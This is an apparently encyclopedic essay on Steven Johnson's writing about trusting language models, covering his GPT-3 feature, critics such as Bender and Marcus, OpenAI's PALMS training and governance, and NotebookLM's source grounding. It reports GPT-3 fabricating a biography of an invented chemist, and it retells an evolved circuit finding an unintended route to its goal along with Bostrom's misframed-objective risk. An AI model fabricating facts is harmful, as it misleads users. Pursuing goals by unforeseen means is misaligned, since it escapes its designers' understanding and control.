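# Steven Johnson on trusting language models, from GPT-3 to NotebookLM

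## Johnson's ideas before he wrote about language models

Steven Johnson is an American author of popular books about science, technology and the history of innovation. In April 2022 he published a feature in The New York Times Magazine on whether people could trust language models, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. That summer he began working with Google on a research tool that became NotebookLM and has been called Gemini Notebook since July 2026. His main argument is that a model deserves more trust when it answers from documents the user has chosen. Since 2022 he has written about trust in language models while helping to make a product based on this argument. When he took up the subject, he had already spent twenty years using software to find connections among his own notes and had published a method for thinking about technologies that might go wrong.

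Johnson studied semiotics, the study of how signs carry meaning, at Brown University, then English literature at Columbia. In the 1990s he co-founded FEED, an early online magazine. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Music boxes, chess, the color purple* counts him among the first writers to grasp what the web could do, and also lists two later sites, Plastic.com and outside.in. He published his first book, *Interface Culture*, in 1997, and had published thirteen by 2021. *Everything Bad Is Good for You* (2005) argued that television dramas and video games had grown more complex and exercised their audiences' minds. *The Ghost Map* (2006) told how John Snow worked out the way cholera spread through London in 1854, and *Extra Life* (2021) was a history of rising life expectancy.

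### Emergence and the adjacent possible

*Emergence* (2001) holds that simple parts following local rules can produce order that nobody designed. Its subjects include ants, brains, cities and software. Its publisher, Simon & Schuster, introduces the idea with a neighbourhood where unconnected shopkeepers, bartenders and property developers each decide where to open or what to build based on what they see nearby. Together they produce a lively district that no one planned.

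The idea of the adjacent possible comes from the complexity scientist Stuart Kauffman, and Johnson made it the subject of an opening chapter in *Where Good Ideas Come From* (2010). It refers to the limited set of changes that a living or cultural system can make at a given moment. In *Adjacent Possible*, the newsletter he named after the idea, Johnson compares this to a chess game at its halfway point, when the rules and the position of the pieces allow certain moves and exclude many more. Similarly, nobody, however clever, could have invented a microwave oven in 1650, because it needed electric power and a tube that generates microwaves, and each of those depended on earlier inventions. By the middle of the twentieth century those inventions existed, and the oven had become imaginable.

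Neither idea implies that the results will be good. A neighbourhood can become a slum without anyone planning it, and a newly possible invention may leave people worse off.

### Software that connects notes

From about 2002, Johnson kept an archive of his own writings and notes, along with a few thousand quotations from books he had read. In *Tool for Thought*, an essay for The New York Times, Johnson (2005) describes how he used it. He began with a custom program by Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer at the National Institute for Technology and Liberal Education, and then moved to a commercial one, DEVONthink. He would paste in a paragraph he had just written, for example on how the brain reads faces, and ask for similar passages. The program would return quotations about the nerves behind facial expressions, the evolution of the smile, and chimpanzees. One of these would remind him of something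 he had forgotten, he would ask for more passages like it, and after a few rounds he had the beginnings of a larger idea.

The software did this by tracking how often words appear near each other, so that a search for "dog" could also turn up passages containing only "canine". While working on the history of London's sewers, Johnson ran a search that included the word "sewage" several times. Because "waste" often occurs near "sewage", the program returned a passage on how vertebrates evolved bones out of the calcium waste of their cells. This led him to think about how both cities and bodies find uses for what they discard, and he thought he might get a whole chapter out of it. He had made the link himself but doubted he would have done so without the program, so he settled on calling the idea a collaboration. He was still using DEVONthink four years later. *Steven Johnson Writes about DEVONthink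 Again* (Böhnisch-Volkmann, 2009), a post on the software maker's blog, quotes a magazine article in which Johnson calls the program "a kind of connection machine".

Johnson's 2005 essay already contains half of his later answer on trust. He saw a fundamental difference between searching documents by strangers and searching a library he had put together himself. His reason was mostly that wandering through his own collection felt like wandering through his own memory and gave him ideas. Accuracy was hardly an issue, because the program could only return passages that somebody had written and he had saved, and a poor match wasted only a few seconds. When a program writes its own sentences, a reader has to ask whether they are accurate, and the essay doesn't address whether a well-chosen library would make them so.

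### *Farsighted* and superintelligent machines

Johnson's *Farsighted*, published by Penguin Random House in September 2018, is about slow decisions whose consequences last for years, whereas most popular books on decision-making deal with snap judgements. According to the personal review site jrev-reviews, it has one chapter each on mapping a decision, predicting where each path leads and choosing, followed by a chapter on global choices and another on personal ones.

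For Johnson, mapping a decision means looking at it from every field that bears on it and finding more options than the obvious ones. His term for this is "full spectrum". He explained on a podcast from Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, that the metaphor comes from audio, where it means the whole range of sound instead of one narrow band. His opening example is Collect Pond in Manhattan, a source of fresh water that tanneries and rubbish had fouled by the late eighteenth century. The city considered cleaning it up and building a park, but property investors did not believe people would live that far north, so the city filled in the pond and houses were built on top. The houses sank, the ground stank, and the area became Five Points, a notorious slum. Johnson calls this a 500-year mistake, since a successful park can last for centuries. He cites the management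 professor Paul Nutt on the value of extra options. According to Nutt's figures, which appear in a critical review of the book at The Good Men Project, decisions with a single option looked successful in hindsight half the time, compared with two thirds of the time for those with two or more alternatives.

Johnson distrusts single forecasts. He prefers scenario planning, in which people write several stories about the future, as strategists at the oil company Shell did in the 1970s. His favourite version has one story where things get better, one where they get worse and one where they get weird. The psychologist Gary Klein's "premortem" comes later, when a group has almost decided on a plan. Its members assume the plan has failed disastrously and tell the story of how it happened. People who have to explain a failure notice flaws they miss when asked only whether they see any. The Obama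 administration ran such an exercise before its 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan. As Johnson told Anthony, in *Decisions, decisions*, the planners realised that Pakistan might respond by blocking American supply routes to Afghanistan, and the United States opened a different route six weeks before the raid.

Choosing means using all this to weigh the options against one another. Johnson compares his approach with the list of arguments for and against marriage that Charles Darwin wrote in the late 1830s, a technique he thinks most people have yet to improve on. He promises better outcomes on average, but no certainty in any one case. That average improvement is hard to test because nobody can see how the option they rejected would have turned out, so he relies on studies of mock juries, where researchers can check whether a group reached the right verdict. The reviewer in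 The New York Times' *How Do We Make the Long-Term Decisions That Matter?* (2018) finished the book more aware of how hard such decisions are, but unsure of being any better equipped to make them.

The same review lists which artificial intelligence to release into the world among the book's dilemmas. Johnson described his treatment of it in *Seeing into the Future* (2018), by Johnson, Dixon and Chokshi, a podcast conversation from the investment firm a16z. He grouped the threat from superintelligence, meaning machines that far exceed human thought, with climate change because both involve decisions whose consequences are decades away. He saw the debate as a sign of progress because people were arguing about a problem they did not yet have but might have in fifty years. In Next Big Idea Club's *How to Get Better at Predicting the Future*, he said that people should have done the same for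 social media ten years earlier, and that technology companies have an ethical duty to run premortems on new products. That standard has applied to his own work since he joined Google. The Good Men Project's reviewer thought the chapter on global choices was the weakest in the book, and complained that Johnson gets sidetracked there by the part AI and superintelligent machines might play in future decisions.

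Johnson wrote about how dangerous superintelligent machines might be in *Superintelligence Now!*, an essay for How We Get To Next, after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He builds the essay on an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell at the University of Sussex, who used evolutionary software to design an oscillator, a circuit that puts out a regular pulse. The program tried random connections among a set of transistors, kept the arrangements whose output came closest to a pulse, varied those, and repeated the process. It arrived at a steady signal, but the two researchers could find no oscillator on the board. The circuit was working as a radio, using the board's printed tracks as an antenna to pick up faint radio waves from other computers in the room and amplifying them.

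This is another example of emergence, but a more troubling one. Johnson concluded that people who build intelligent machines by such methods may not understand how the machines reach their goals, or what they will draw on to do it. He took from Bostrom the idea that a badly framed objective is enough to make a machine dangerous, even without consciousness or malice. A powerful enough system told to maximise human happiness, for example, might stimulate the pleasure centres of every brain on the planet. Johnson judged superintelligence a less likely threat than climate change or nuclear weapons, but more likely than either to end the species if it did come. He still ended the essay hopefully, because people have only recently learned to foresee slow-moving problems at all. Stewart Brand of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes very long-term thinking, cautioned him that it is helpful to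 define a problem early but a mistake to define the solution too closely, which applies to the book as well as the essay.

Johnson made his most definite proposal in 2017, in a New York Times Magazine article about sending messages to extraterrestrials. He wanted decisions that carry even a slight risk of human extinction, such as those about superintelligent computers, to be treated as a special class and put under some new form of global oversight, though he did not say who would provide it. Without these changes, he wrote, "by default the gamblers will always set the agenda". Centauri Dreams' *Wrestling with METI* (2017) quotes the passage.

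In his newsletter, Johnson calls himself "an optimist by nature" and says his work centres on two questions: where good ideas come from, and how to keep them "from turning against us". The essay on superintelligence shows that he took the second question seriously. But before 2022, the machines he worried about were ones that might do something catastrophic. A machine that misinforms its reader is a smaller but much more immediate problem, and it depends on how language models work.

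### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. The network is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-3, the model at the centre of Johnson's 2022 feature, has 175 billion of them. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word.

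Suppose the training text includes the sentence "Snow traced the outbreak to a water pump". The model receives everything up to "water" and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Say it gives "pump" 2 per cent. The training program scores this with the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −ln *p*

If the model gives "pump" a probability of 2 per cent, the loss is about 3.9. The program then calculates whether a slight increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, and adjusts the weights accordingly. If "pump" later gets 50 per cent, the loss falls to 0.7. Over hundreds of billions of tokens, the weights come to encode grammar, style and many facts, because facts help with prediction. Johnson had expected evolutionary software to produce the first superintelligent machine. Language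 models are trained differently, but in both cases nobody writes the rules by hand and the builders struggle to explain how the program reached a given answer.

The model writes by picking a token according to the probabilities it has calculated, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Developers usually train the model further before offering it to the public as an assistant. They train it on sample conversations and reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

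A language model can draw on information from its context window and its parametric memory. The context window is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that the model can process at once. The user's question and any attached documents must fit within it. GPT-3's held 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words; some later models accept a million tokens or more. Parametric memory is what the model retains from training, stored in its weights. A reader can check an answer against an attached document, but no one can trace a fact in the weights back to the page it came from.

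A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support in its sources. Next-word training rewards probable text, and an invented journal article with a believable author and year can be very probable. A true statement is also a hallucination if a user asks for a summary of a document and the model adds a fact that isn't in it. This part of the definition matters for Johnson's answer. Putting the document in the context window makes the model more likely to follow it, but the model still computes every token with the same weights, so what it learned in training can still appear in the answer.

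## The 2022 feature on GPT-3 and the dispute over it

The New York Times Magazine published Johnson's feature online on 15 April 2022 under the title *A.I. Is Mastering Language. Should We Trust What It Says?* He had worked on it for about seven months, according to *The Writing On The Wall*, a post in his newsletter, Adjacent Possible. The feature ran to almost ten thousand words and asked whether GPT-3 understood anything, whether people could trust it, and who should decide what such programs do. OpenAI, which developed GPT-3, had opened it to a small group of programmers in the summer of 2020 and would release ChatGPT seven months after the feature appeared.

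### Did GPT-3 understand what it wrote?

Johnson wrote that no one really knew whether GPT-3 handled concepts or only imitated patterns of text. He leaned towards thinking that it handled concepts, and he offered several pieces of evidence, some of them about other models.

In December 2021 the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind announced a model called Gopher. Its score on a set of reading exam questions, RACE-h, suggested to Johnson that it read as well as an average high school student. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper behind the announcement, gives Gopher 71.6 per cent and humans 69.4 per cent. The human figure comes from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for small tasks. On questions that were clear and had correct answer keys, people could reach 94.2 per cent. A system built from much smaller models and trained for this kind of test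 had already scored 90.5 per cent, and few people would conclude that it understood more than Gopher did. The DeepMind researchers thought the questions might contain statistical patterns that give away the right answer. Gopher's score was also out of date when the feature appeared, because *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published in March 2022, had reported 82.3 per cent for its successor, Chinchilla. The test was good evidence that models were improving quickly, but much weaker evidence that they understood what they read.

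Johnson also asked GPT-3 for an essay on metafiction, fiction that draws attention to its own making, in the work of the Italian novelist Italo Calvino. It returned five orderly paragraphs, and a Google search found none of the sentences online. The search rules out copying from pages Google had indexed, but not paraphrase. It also doesn't show that GPT-3 understood the subject, because a program that picks each word by probability routinely produces new sentences, including nonsense. GPT-3 could also copy. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, asked it for Robert Frost's "The Road Not Taken" and got the first twelve lines word for word.

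To make it less likely that GPT-3 would simply paraphrase existing text, Johnson asked it for a paper comparing the music of Brian Eno, the English ambient musician, to a dolphin. GPT-3 wrote that both evoke joy and serenity and that both defy categorisation, which Johnson recognised as a classic dodge. He was impressed by a subtle link between Eno's innovations and echolocation. But the sentence in question only states that dolphins are among the few animals that echolocate and that Eno is known for experimenting, so Johnson supplied most of the link himself. The exercise does show that GPT-3 could apply the form of a comparative essay to two subjects that had probably not appeared together in its training data.

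Johnson's best evidence was an artificial neuron in CLIP, an OpenAI model for images. In March 2021 OpenAI's researchers reported that the neuron responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man, people in Spider-Man costumes and even a picture of the word "spider". They called it the Spider-Man neuron. A single unit that tracks a concept across such different forms is hard to describe as surface imitation. But CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions, so it had a connection between words and visible things that GPT-3, which learned only from text, lacked.

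The last example was a story that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, gave to the company's LaMDA model. Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer, and while she is out Bob hides them under a sofa cushion. When Agüera y Arcas asked where Alice would look first, LaMDA's answer was the drawer. The correct answer requires distinguishing where Alice believes the glasses are from where they actually are. However, psychologists have long used such stories to test children, so the training text probably contained many of them. The example was also a single exchange, chosen by an employee of the company that built the model, and it doesn't show whether a small change to the story would have produced a wrong answer.

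### Pastiche, world knowledge and parrots

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has long criticised this approach to AI, told Johnson that GPT-3 was "an amazing version of pastiche generation". He compared it to a student who plagiarises by changing a few words without putting the ideas together. Marcus's description accounts for much of Johnson's evidence, since pastiche can be fluent, original in its wording and well organised.

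Johnson replied in his newsletter to Marcus, who had recently published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Johnson compared how two generations of OpenAI's models continued the opening of an old New Yorker profile of Ernest Hemingway. GPT-2, from 2019, had put a puddle of red gravy in the front yard and given Hemingway a red beard. GPT-3 wrote a believable account of a visit to New York, with breakfast among magazine editors and dinner at the Stork Club. That June the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, pointing out that later models had fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

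Progress since 2022 has weakened the claim that language models would hit a wall. Johnson had noted in passing that models were still poor at logic and mathematics, which was true at the time. In tests by Solaiman and Dennison, GPT-3 got about 26 per cent of two-digit multiplications right. Language models now do research mathematics. The DeepMind researchers had thought it unlikely that greater size *alone* would bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical reasoning, and this progress doesn't quite refute them, because developers have also changed how they train models. Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that such models, unlike parrots, gain information from their own output, though they may lack a full understanding of the concepts involved.

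Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute had a different objection, which Johnson quoted from one of her columns. In the sentence "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going slower," a reader has to know what vehicles are and what passing is to understand that "it" refers to the truck. Mitchell held that a machine exposed only to language could not learn this. Johnson responded with a story GPT-3 had written about Lulu, a poodle who becomes a billiards champion. The story relies on sensible assumptions, for example that a poodle would have to jump onto the table to play. Johnson doesn't mention that it also has Lulu begging to visit a pool hall while her owners have an unused pool table at home. Current models handle sentences like Mitchell's easily, and many learn from images as well as text, so her objection to machines exposed only to language applies to fewer of them.

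Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the most far-reaching criticism. She responded to the feature in an essay, *On NYT Magazine on AI: Resist the Urge to be Impressed*. The account of her position here is based instead on her remarks to Johnson, a 2023 magazine profile and a 2026 encyclopedia article.

Bender starts from the difference between the form of language and its meaning. Weil (2023), in *You Are Not a Parrot*, retells a thought experiment that Bender published with Alexander Koller in 2020. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages by cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and takes the place of one of them. The other doesn't notice until asking how to fight off a bear with some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors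 introduced the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning".

A stochastic parrot writes new sentences, so Johnson's search for the Calvino essay doesn't refute the argument. Neither does his observation that GPT-3 had learned English grammar without being programmed with it, because Bender accepts that models learn form. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) explains that models seem to do more because people make sense of words by working out what the writer must have been trying to convey. They do this by reflex, even when there was no writer, and so imagine a mind behind the text. Her early example is ELIZA, a simple program of 1966 that mostly turned users' statements back into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the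 room so that she could talk to it in private.

Bender's account is a serious problem for the feature because much of Johnson's evidence is his own reaction to what he read. He wrote that GPT-3's first answers sent a shiver down his spine. He also found a connection in the Eno essay that is barely in the text, as Bender's account would predict.

Not all linguists accept Bender's idea of meaning. Christopher Manning of Stanford told Weil that words don't need to point to things in the world, and he defines a word's meaning by the contexts in which it appears. On that view, a language model learns meaning from text. Manning is also a partner in a venture firm that invests in AI, whereas Bender has no financial stake. The octopus example has turned out to be a poor prediction, because a web-sized training set, unlike two people's messages, contains plenty about bears, and a current model will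 give usable advice about them.

Several recent papers reject the parrot label. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) calls it "an insult to people's intelligence". *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tasks modelled on invented languages to test the strong claim that word statistics and surface patterns explain everything a model does, and finds explanations that involve meaning much more convincing. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that the worries behind the label are real, including those about training data, but argues that they don't show that next-word training limits what a finished system can do. Bender hasn't changed her view. She replies that claims about abilities such as reasoning are extrapolations from a limited set of tests, and that nobody has a theory of how the models get their results. The DeepMind researchers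 had a similar worry about their reading test in 2021. The strong form of the parrot claim is now very hard to defend as an account of what models can do. Bender's point that readers imagine a mind behind the text doesn't depend on that claim, and it matters more as models improve, because more convincing text makes a mind easier to imagine.

### Could people trust it?

Johnson thought that the debate over whether to trust language models was more heated than the one over whether they understand. The two questions are separate, since a reader can rely on a railway timetable, which understands nothing.

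Johnson once asked GPT-3 for an essay on the "Belgian chemist and political philosopher Antoine De Machelet", whom he had made up. It returned a biography in which De Machelet was born in Ghent on 2 October 1798 and became known for his work on the conservation of energy. GPT-3 and its rivals could also produce racist language, conspiracy theories and health advice that could kill someone. Johnson blamed the training data, because a large enough collection of text has to come from the open web, which is full of prejudice and falsehood. This explains the racism better than it explains the De Machelet biography. A model trained only on accurate encyclopedias could still have invented the biography, because the request implied that he existed and a biography was the most likely text to follow. Johnson's Hemingway comparison also shows a model inventing details. He admitted that the visit to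 the Stork Club was presumably invented, so GPT-3 was more plausible than GPT-2 but no more truthful, which made its errors harder to catch.

Johnson expected that software like GPT-3 might soon replace search engines for complicated questions, which makes invented facts a central problem. Bender considers chatbots unsuitable for finding information at all. Johnson's later answer, developed at Google, was to have a model work from documents the user had selected. A hint of this approach appears in his newsletter post, where he imagines training a version of GPT-3 only on the books and articles a person has read and everything they have written.

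Critics of uncurated data worried more about prejudice than invention. Bender told Johnson that the technology industry let people build and sell these systems on "foundations of uncurated data", and Meredith Whittaker of the watchdog group AI Now called that data "congealed detritus". Gebru left Google in the dispute over the parrots paper. She says the company fired her, and Google maintains that she resigned. Wladawsky-Berger (2022), in a blog post on the feature, cites the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which found that a model with 280 billion weights produced 29 per cent more toxic text under provocation than a much smaller one from 2018. *Scaling Language Models*, which describes Gopher, a model of that size, reports that larger models gave more toxic replies to toxic prompts, though the effect levelled off at about 7 billion weights. Without a prompt, toxicity was low and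 did not rise with size.

### PALMS and the question of whose values

OpenAI had published a possible remedy in June 2021, the Process for Adapting Language Models to Society, or PALMS. Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive subjects, among them health, terrorism and injustice, and wrote the position they wanted GPT-3 to take on each. On health, for example, it should not diagnose illnesses or prescribe treatment. They then wrote 80 questions, 70 on broad topics such as San Francisco's lack of new housing and ten on subjects where the model had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. A professional writer answered each question in 40 to 340 words, using the researchers' outlines for the ten difficult ones. Solaiman and Dennison then fine-tuned GPT-3, giving it a short extra round of training on these answers.

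To test the result, the researchers asked the model 40 more questions. Software estimated how toxic the answers would seem, and three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which version of GPT-3 had written it. The final step was to look for remaining weaknesses, add examples and repeat the process. Toxicity fell and ratings rose, most of all in the largest model, while its other abilities barely changed. The average rating rose from 2.79 to 3.87 for answers on injustice, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 for those on terrorism. Fine-tuning on ordinary passages from books and Wikipedia had much less effect, so the improvement didn't come from good prose alone.

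Johnson reprinted answers from two versions of GPT-3 to the question "Why are prisons full of Black and Brown people?" The original model produced a joke, "Because they have to go somewhere", followed by an apology for it, a claim to be a man who had been in prison, and a condemnation of mass incarceration. The retrained model produced a sober answer about slavery and inherited poverty, which concluded that poverty is why certain groups end up in prison so often. Johnson thought the new answer showed more of what he called discretion, and at first he agreed with it. On a second reading, it seemed to him to contain some of the "foundational premises of critical race theory". He thought it was close to the truth, but knew that many Americans would vehemently disagree, and he wondered who had the right to teach a machine one side of the argument.

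Solaiman and Dennison had the opposite complaint. They considered both answers misleading and criticised the second for leaving out racism in the criminal justice system. An answer based on critical race theory would hardly omit that, so Johnson's label was doubtful. But the disagreement supports his larger point, since he and the researchers who designed the training could not agree on which way the answer leaned.

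Solaiman and Dennison acknowledged that the positions in their PALMS paper came from an American point of view shaped by American law and industry, and they did not intend them to be universal. They also thought neutrality was impossible, because "lack of a position is still a position". *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) adds that the values of the engineers, writers and raters all matter in such a process. For PALMS, 74 per cent of the raters were white and none was over 54. Solaiman and Dennison thought their method could in theory make GPT-3 support nearly any position, so someone with very different values could use it just as well.

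PALMS did not solve the problem of trust, even judged by its own aims. When a test question described a teacher sexually abusing a child, the retrained model identified the abuse and suggested people who could help, but it also advised the child to be grateful for having a choice, which the researchers called actively harmful. They scored answers for toxicity and for agreement with their positions, but not separately for truth, so the method offered little protection against another fabrication like De Machelet.

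### Who should decide?

In 2022 OpenAI's executives and board made the decisions, and Johnson spent much of the feature on how the organisation had tried to keep investors from controlling them. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit, promising to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its founders soon realised that they needed far more computing power than donations would buy, and in March 2019 they set up a company with capped profits. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Any further profit went to the nonprofit, which kept legal control. Sceptics believed that an idealistic organisation was simply turning into an ordinary company.

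OpenAI has since removed the cap on returns. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 OpenAI's board decided to keep the nonprofit in control, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On 28 October the company became a public benefit corporation, which must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, and Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent. All shareholders have conventional stock, with no limit on returns. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them. But at the restructuring, all but one of the Foundation's own directors also sat on the company's board, and one more was due to leave the company's board within a year.

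Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Johnson that the company could release models slowly because it was free from ordinary investors. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for six months and at first reviewed developers before giving them access to GPT-3. "Gradual change in the world is better than sudden change," Altman said, and his colleague Mira Murati wanted to learn while the stakes were very low. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Weil reports that a million people signed up within five days. Altman could still argue that it's safer for people to get used to weak models before strong ones arrive, but the stakes were no longer very low.

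Johnson wanted more people to have a say. He noted that OpenAI's leaders were not even a representative sample of San Francisco, let alone humanity. Altman liked the idea of letting the public vote on a model's values, but OpenAI had not explained how this would work. Open-source groups might build competing models if computing became cheap enough. Marcus proposed an international effort modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member countries share the cost of its machines. He cared as much about the quality of the science as about democracy, because he feared that AI would otherwise stay narrow and superficial.

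Governments could also regulate the companies. Bender told Johnson that without democratic regulation these systems would mainly reflect the values of Silicon Valley, and that attempts to teach them anything else were "nothing more than ethics washing", a show of ethics that doesn't change who holds power. PALMS made GPT-3's answers measurably less harmful, so it was more than a show, but OpenAI's own staff chose the positions and no outside body could overrule them. Johnson was far more hopeful about the technology than Bender, but his worry about the prison answer supports much the same conclusion as her criticism.

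Whittaker thought the discussion had started too late. She asked why anyone needed to build these models, pointed out that their most enthusiastic promoters stood to profit from them, and asked why the choice had been "so quickly foreclosed". Johnson replied that he found it hard to imagine the world abandoning this research as it had mostly abandoned biological weapons in the 1970s. That forecast has held up, but it doesn't answer Whittaker's doubt about whether the models are worth having. In *Farsighted* he had advised people facing a long-term decision to look for more options before choosing. Here he dismissed the option of abandoning the research in a few lines and went on to ask how to train language models to be "good citizens".

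## Source grounding: Johnson's answer at Google, 2022 to 2024

PALMS tried to make GPT-3 more trustworthy by changing its weights, which only OpenAI could do. At Google, Johnson worked on source grounding, which has the model answer from documents the user has chosen, without changing its weights.

### From Project Tailwind to NotebookLM

Clay Bavor, who then ran Google Labs, the company's unit for experimental products, and his colleague Josh Woodward had read Johnson's books and knew of his obsession with software for writing. Bavor thought of inviting him to give a talk, but Woodward wondered whether he might come and build something instead. Johnson says in Google's podcast episode *NotebookLM elevates your understanding of anything* that they called him unexpectedly in the summer of 2022 and offered him a small team. He started part-time as a visiting scholar. Four or five people, also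 part-time, built the first prototype in six weeks, according to *The inside story of building NotebookLM* (Gartenberg, 2025). They began showing it to others that October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

An engineer named it Project Tailwind, because writing with it was meant to feel like having the wind at your back. Google announced it in May 2023, and Johnson called the approach "source-grounded AI" in Adjacent Possible's *Project Tailwind*. The model would treat the user's documents as "a kind of ground truth" and work as a research assistant instead of "an all-knowing oracle". He also told his readers that he had stopped writing journalism about current technology for other publications, to avoid a conflict of interest. He would keep writing about the product in his newsletter, but only in free posts.

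On 12 July 2023 Google released the tool to a small group of American users as NotebookLM. In the launch post, *Introducing NotebookLM*, Martin and Johnson (2023) wrote that source grounding "does seem to reduce the risk" of hallucinations, and that users should always check answers against the original documents.

### One question through the system

One of the examples in the launch post is an author who uploads research notes for a biography and asks for a summary of all the times the magician Harry Houdini and the novelist Arthur Conan Doyle interacted. Suppose the notes are as long as a book, at 100,000 words. At three quarters of a word per token, that comes to:

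100,000 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 133,000 tokens

This is about 67 times the window of roughly 2,000 tokens that the team had in 2022, so the early prototype had to cut the notes down before the model could use them. The same notes would fill only 7 per cent of the two-million-token window that Google's Gemini model had by 2024.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does this with a search. Google hasn't published the details of NotebookLM's version, but *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple one used to test models on novels. A program cuts the text into chunks of 512 tokens. A small neural network turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. The network also turns the question into an embedding, and the program picks the three chunks whose embeddings are closest to it. Those chunks total 1,536 tokens, so they would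 have fitted into GPT-3's window with the question. They make up only about 1 per cent of the notes, and the language model never receives the rest.

If the notes describe five meetings between Houdini and Conan Doyle in five widely separated passages, three chunks can't cover them all. The answer will leave some out without any sign that they are missing. A more elaborate version lets the model search again with new queries, up to eight times in *SagaScale*. With a window of two million tokens, the program can skip the search and load all the notes. The window then contains every meeting, but the model still has to find each one among 133,000 tokens.

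Whichever method supplies the text, the model writes its answer from what is in its context window. NotebookLM adds citations, which the user can click to see the cited passages.

Johnson tends to treat the two methods as one. His 2024 essay on context windows uses source grounding and RAG as two names for the same thing, while its companion post, Adjacent Possible's *In The Context Of Long Context*, says that large context windows make source grounding possible. But the work began with a window of about 1,500 words, so source grounding can't have depended on a large one. The same post says that the later window holds 1.5 million words and that "various other tricks" raise the effective limit to 25 million. A collection of that size is almost 17 times larger than the window, so the program must be selecting or condensing the text. A user who believes the model has read everything has no reason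 to suspect that a passage is missing.

The launch post also said that the model could see only what the user had uploaded. This is true of documents, but the model still has the knowledge it gained in training. In December 2024, Lin and Cho uploaded a blank page to NotebookLM and asked it 121 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, and it answered 81 correctly (*Evaluating Source-Based Large Language Models for Preclinical Dermatology Education*, 2026).

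### "You Exist In The Long Context"

Johnson made his fullest case in *You Exist In The Long Context* (November 2024). It begins with a game in which the reader plays a detective investigating a 1911 burglary in New York. Gemini runs the game using the text of Johnson's history book *The Infernal Machine* and a 400-word prompt. Johnson argues that people had paid too much attention to the size of models and too little to their context windows. He describes a model's parametric memory as its long-term memory and its context window as its short-term memory.

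Johnson compares GPT-3 to Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories after surgeons removed part of his brain in 1953 to relieve severe seizures. Molaison could tell old family stories and hold a conversation for a few turns before losing track of it. Brenda Milner, a psychologist who worked with him for many years, said that each time she walked in it was as if they had never met. GPT-3 had learned a great deal in training but lost anything beyond its 1,500-word context window.

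The comparison to Molaison explains GPT-3's forgetfulness well, but a longer context window didn't fix the problem. Text in the window doesn't change the model's weights, so the program has to supply the documents again for each new question. Gemini would be better compared to Molaison with a very thick notebook than to Molaison with his memory restored.

NotebookLM helped Johnson find the comparison. He keeps an "Everything" notebook of his books, articles and research notes, and when he asked it about short-term and long-term memory, it brought up Molaison, whom he had first read about in the 1990s. He credits both himself and the software, as he did for the connection between sewage and bones twenty years earlier.

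Johnson thinks the excitement over ChatGPT also owed more to its context window than to any gain in general intelligence. He writes that it launched in December 2022 with a window of 8,000 tokens, four times GPT-3's. It actually launched on 30 November, and the 8,000 figure is doubtful because the version of ChatGPT's model that OpenAI offered developers in March 2023 had a window of 4,096 tokens, which would be twice GPT-3's. His explanation also leaves out that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on conversations, which GPT-3 was not built for.

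The essay then responds to the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who in early 2023 called language models a "blurry JPEG of the Web". A JPEG saves space by discarding image detail, and Chiang meant that a model keeps only an approximation of the text it learned from. Johnson accepts this for parametric memory, but says the analogy does not hold for text in the context window, and calls NotebookLM "a high-resolution snapshot of your documents". The window does hold the exact words, but the model can still lose detail when it composes the answer.

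His best evidence comes from early 2024, when he gave the full manuscript of *The Infernal Machine* to a Gemini model with a million-token context window. The book was unpublished, so neither its text nor any review of it could have been in the training data. He asked for four places where he hints at a future event without revealing it. Gemini quoted a passage from the preface about a cheap suitcase in the basement of New York's police headquarters and the faint ticking of a clock, and connected it to the bombing of the headquarters some 200 pages later. The passage never mentions a bomb, and Johnson thought that noticing the omission was "something very close to human understanding".

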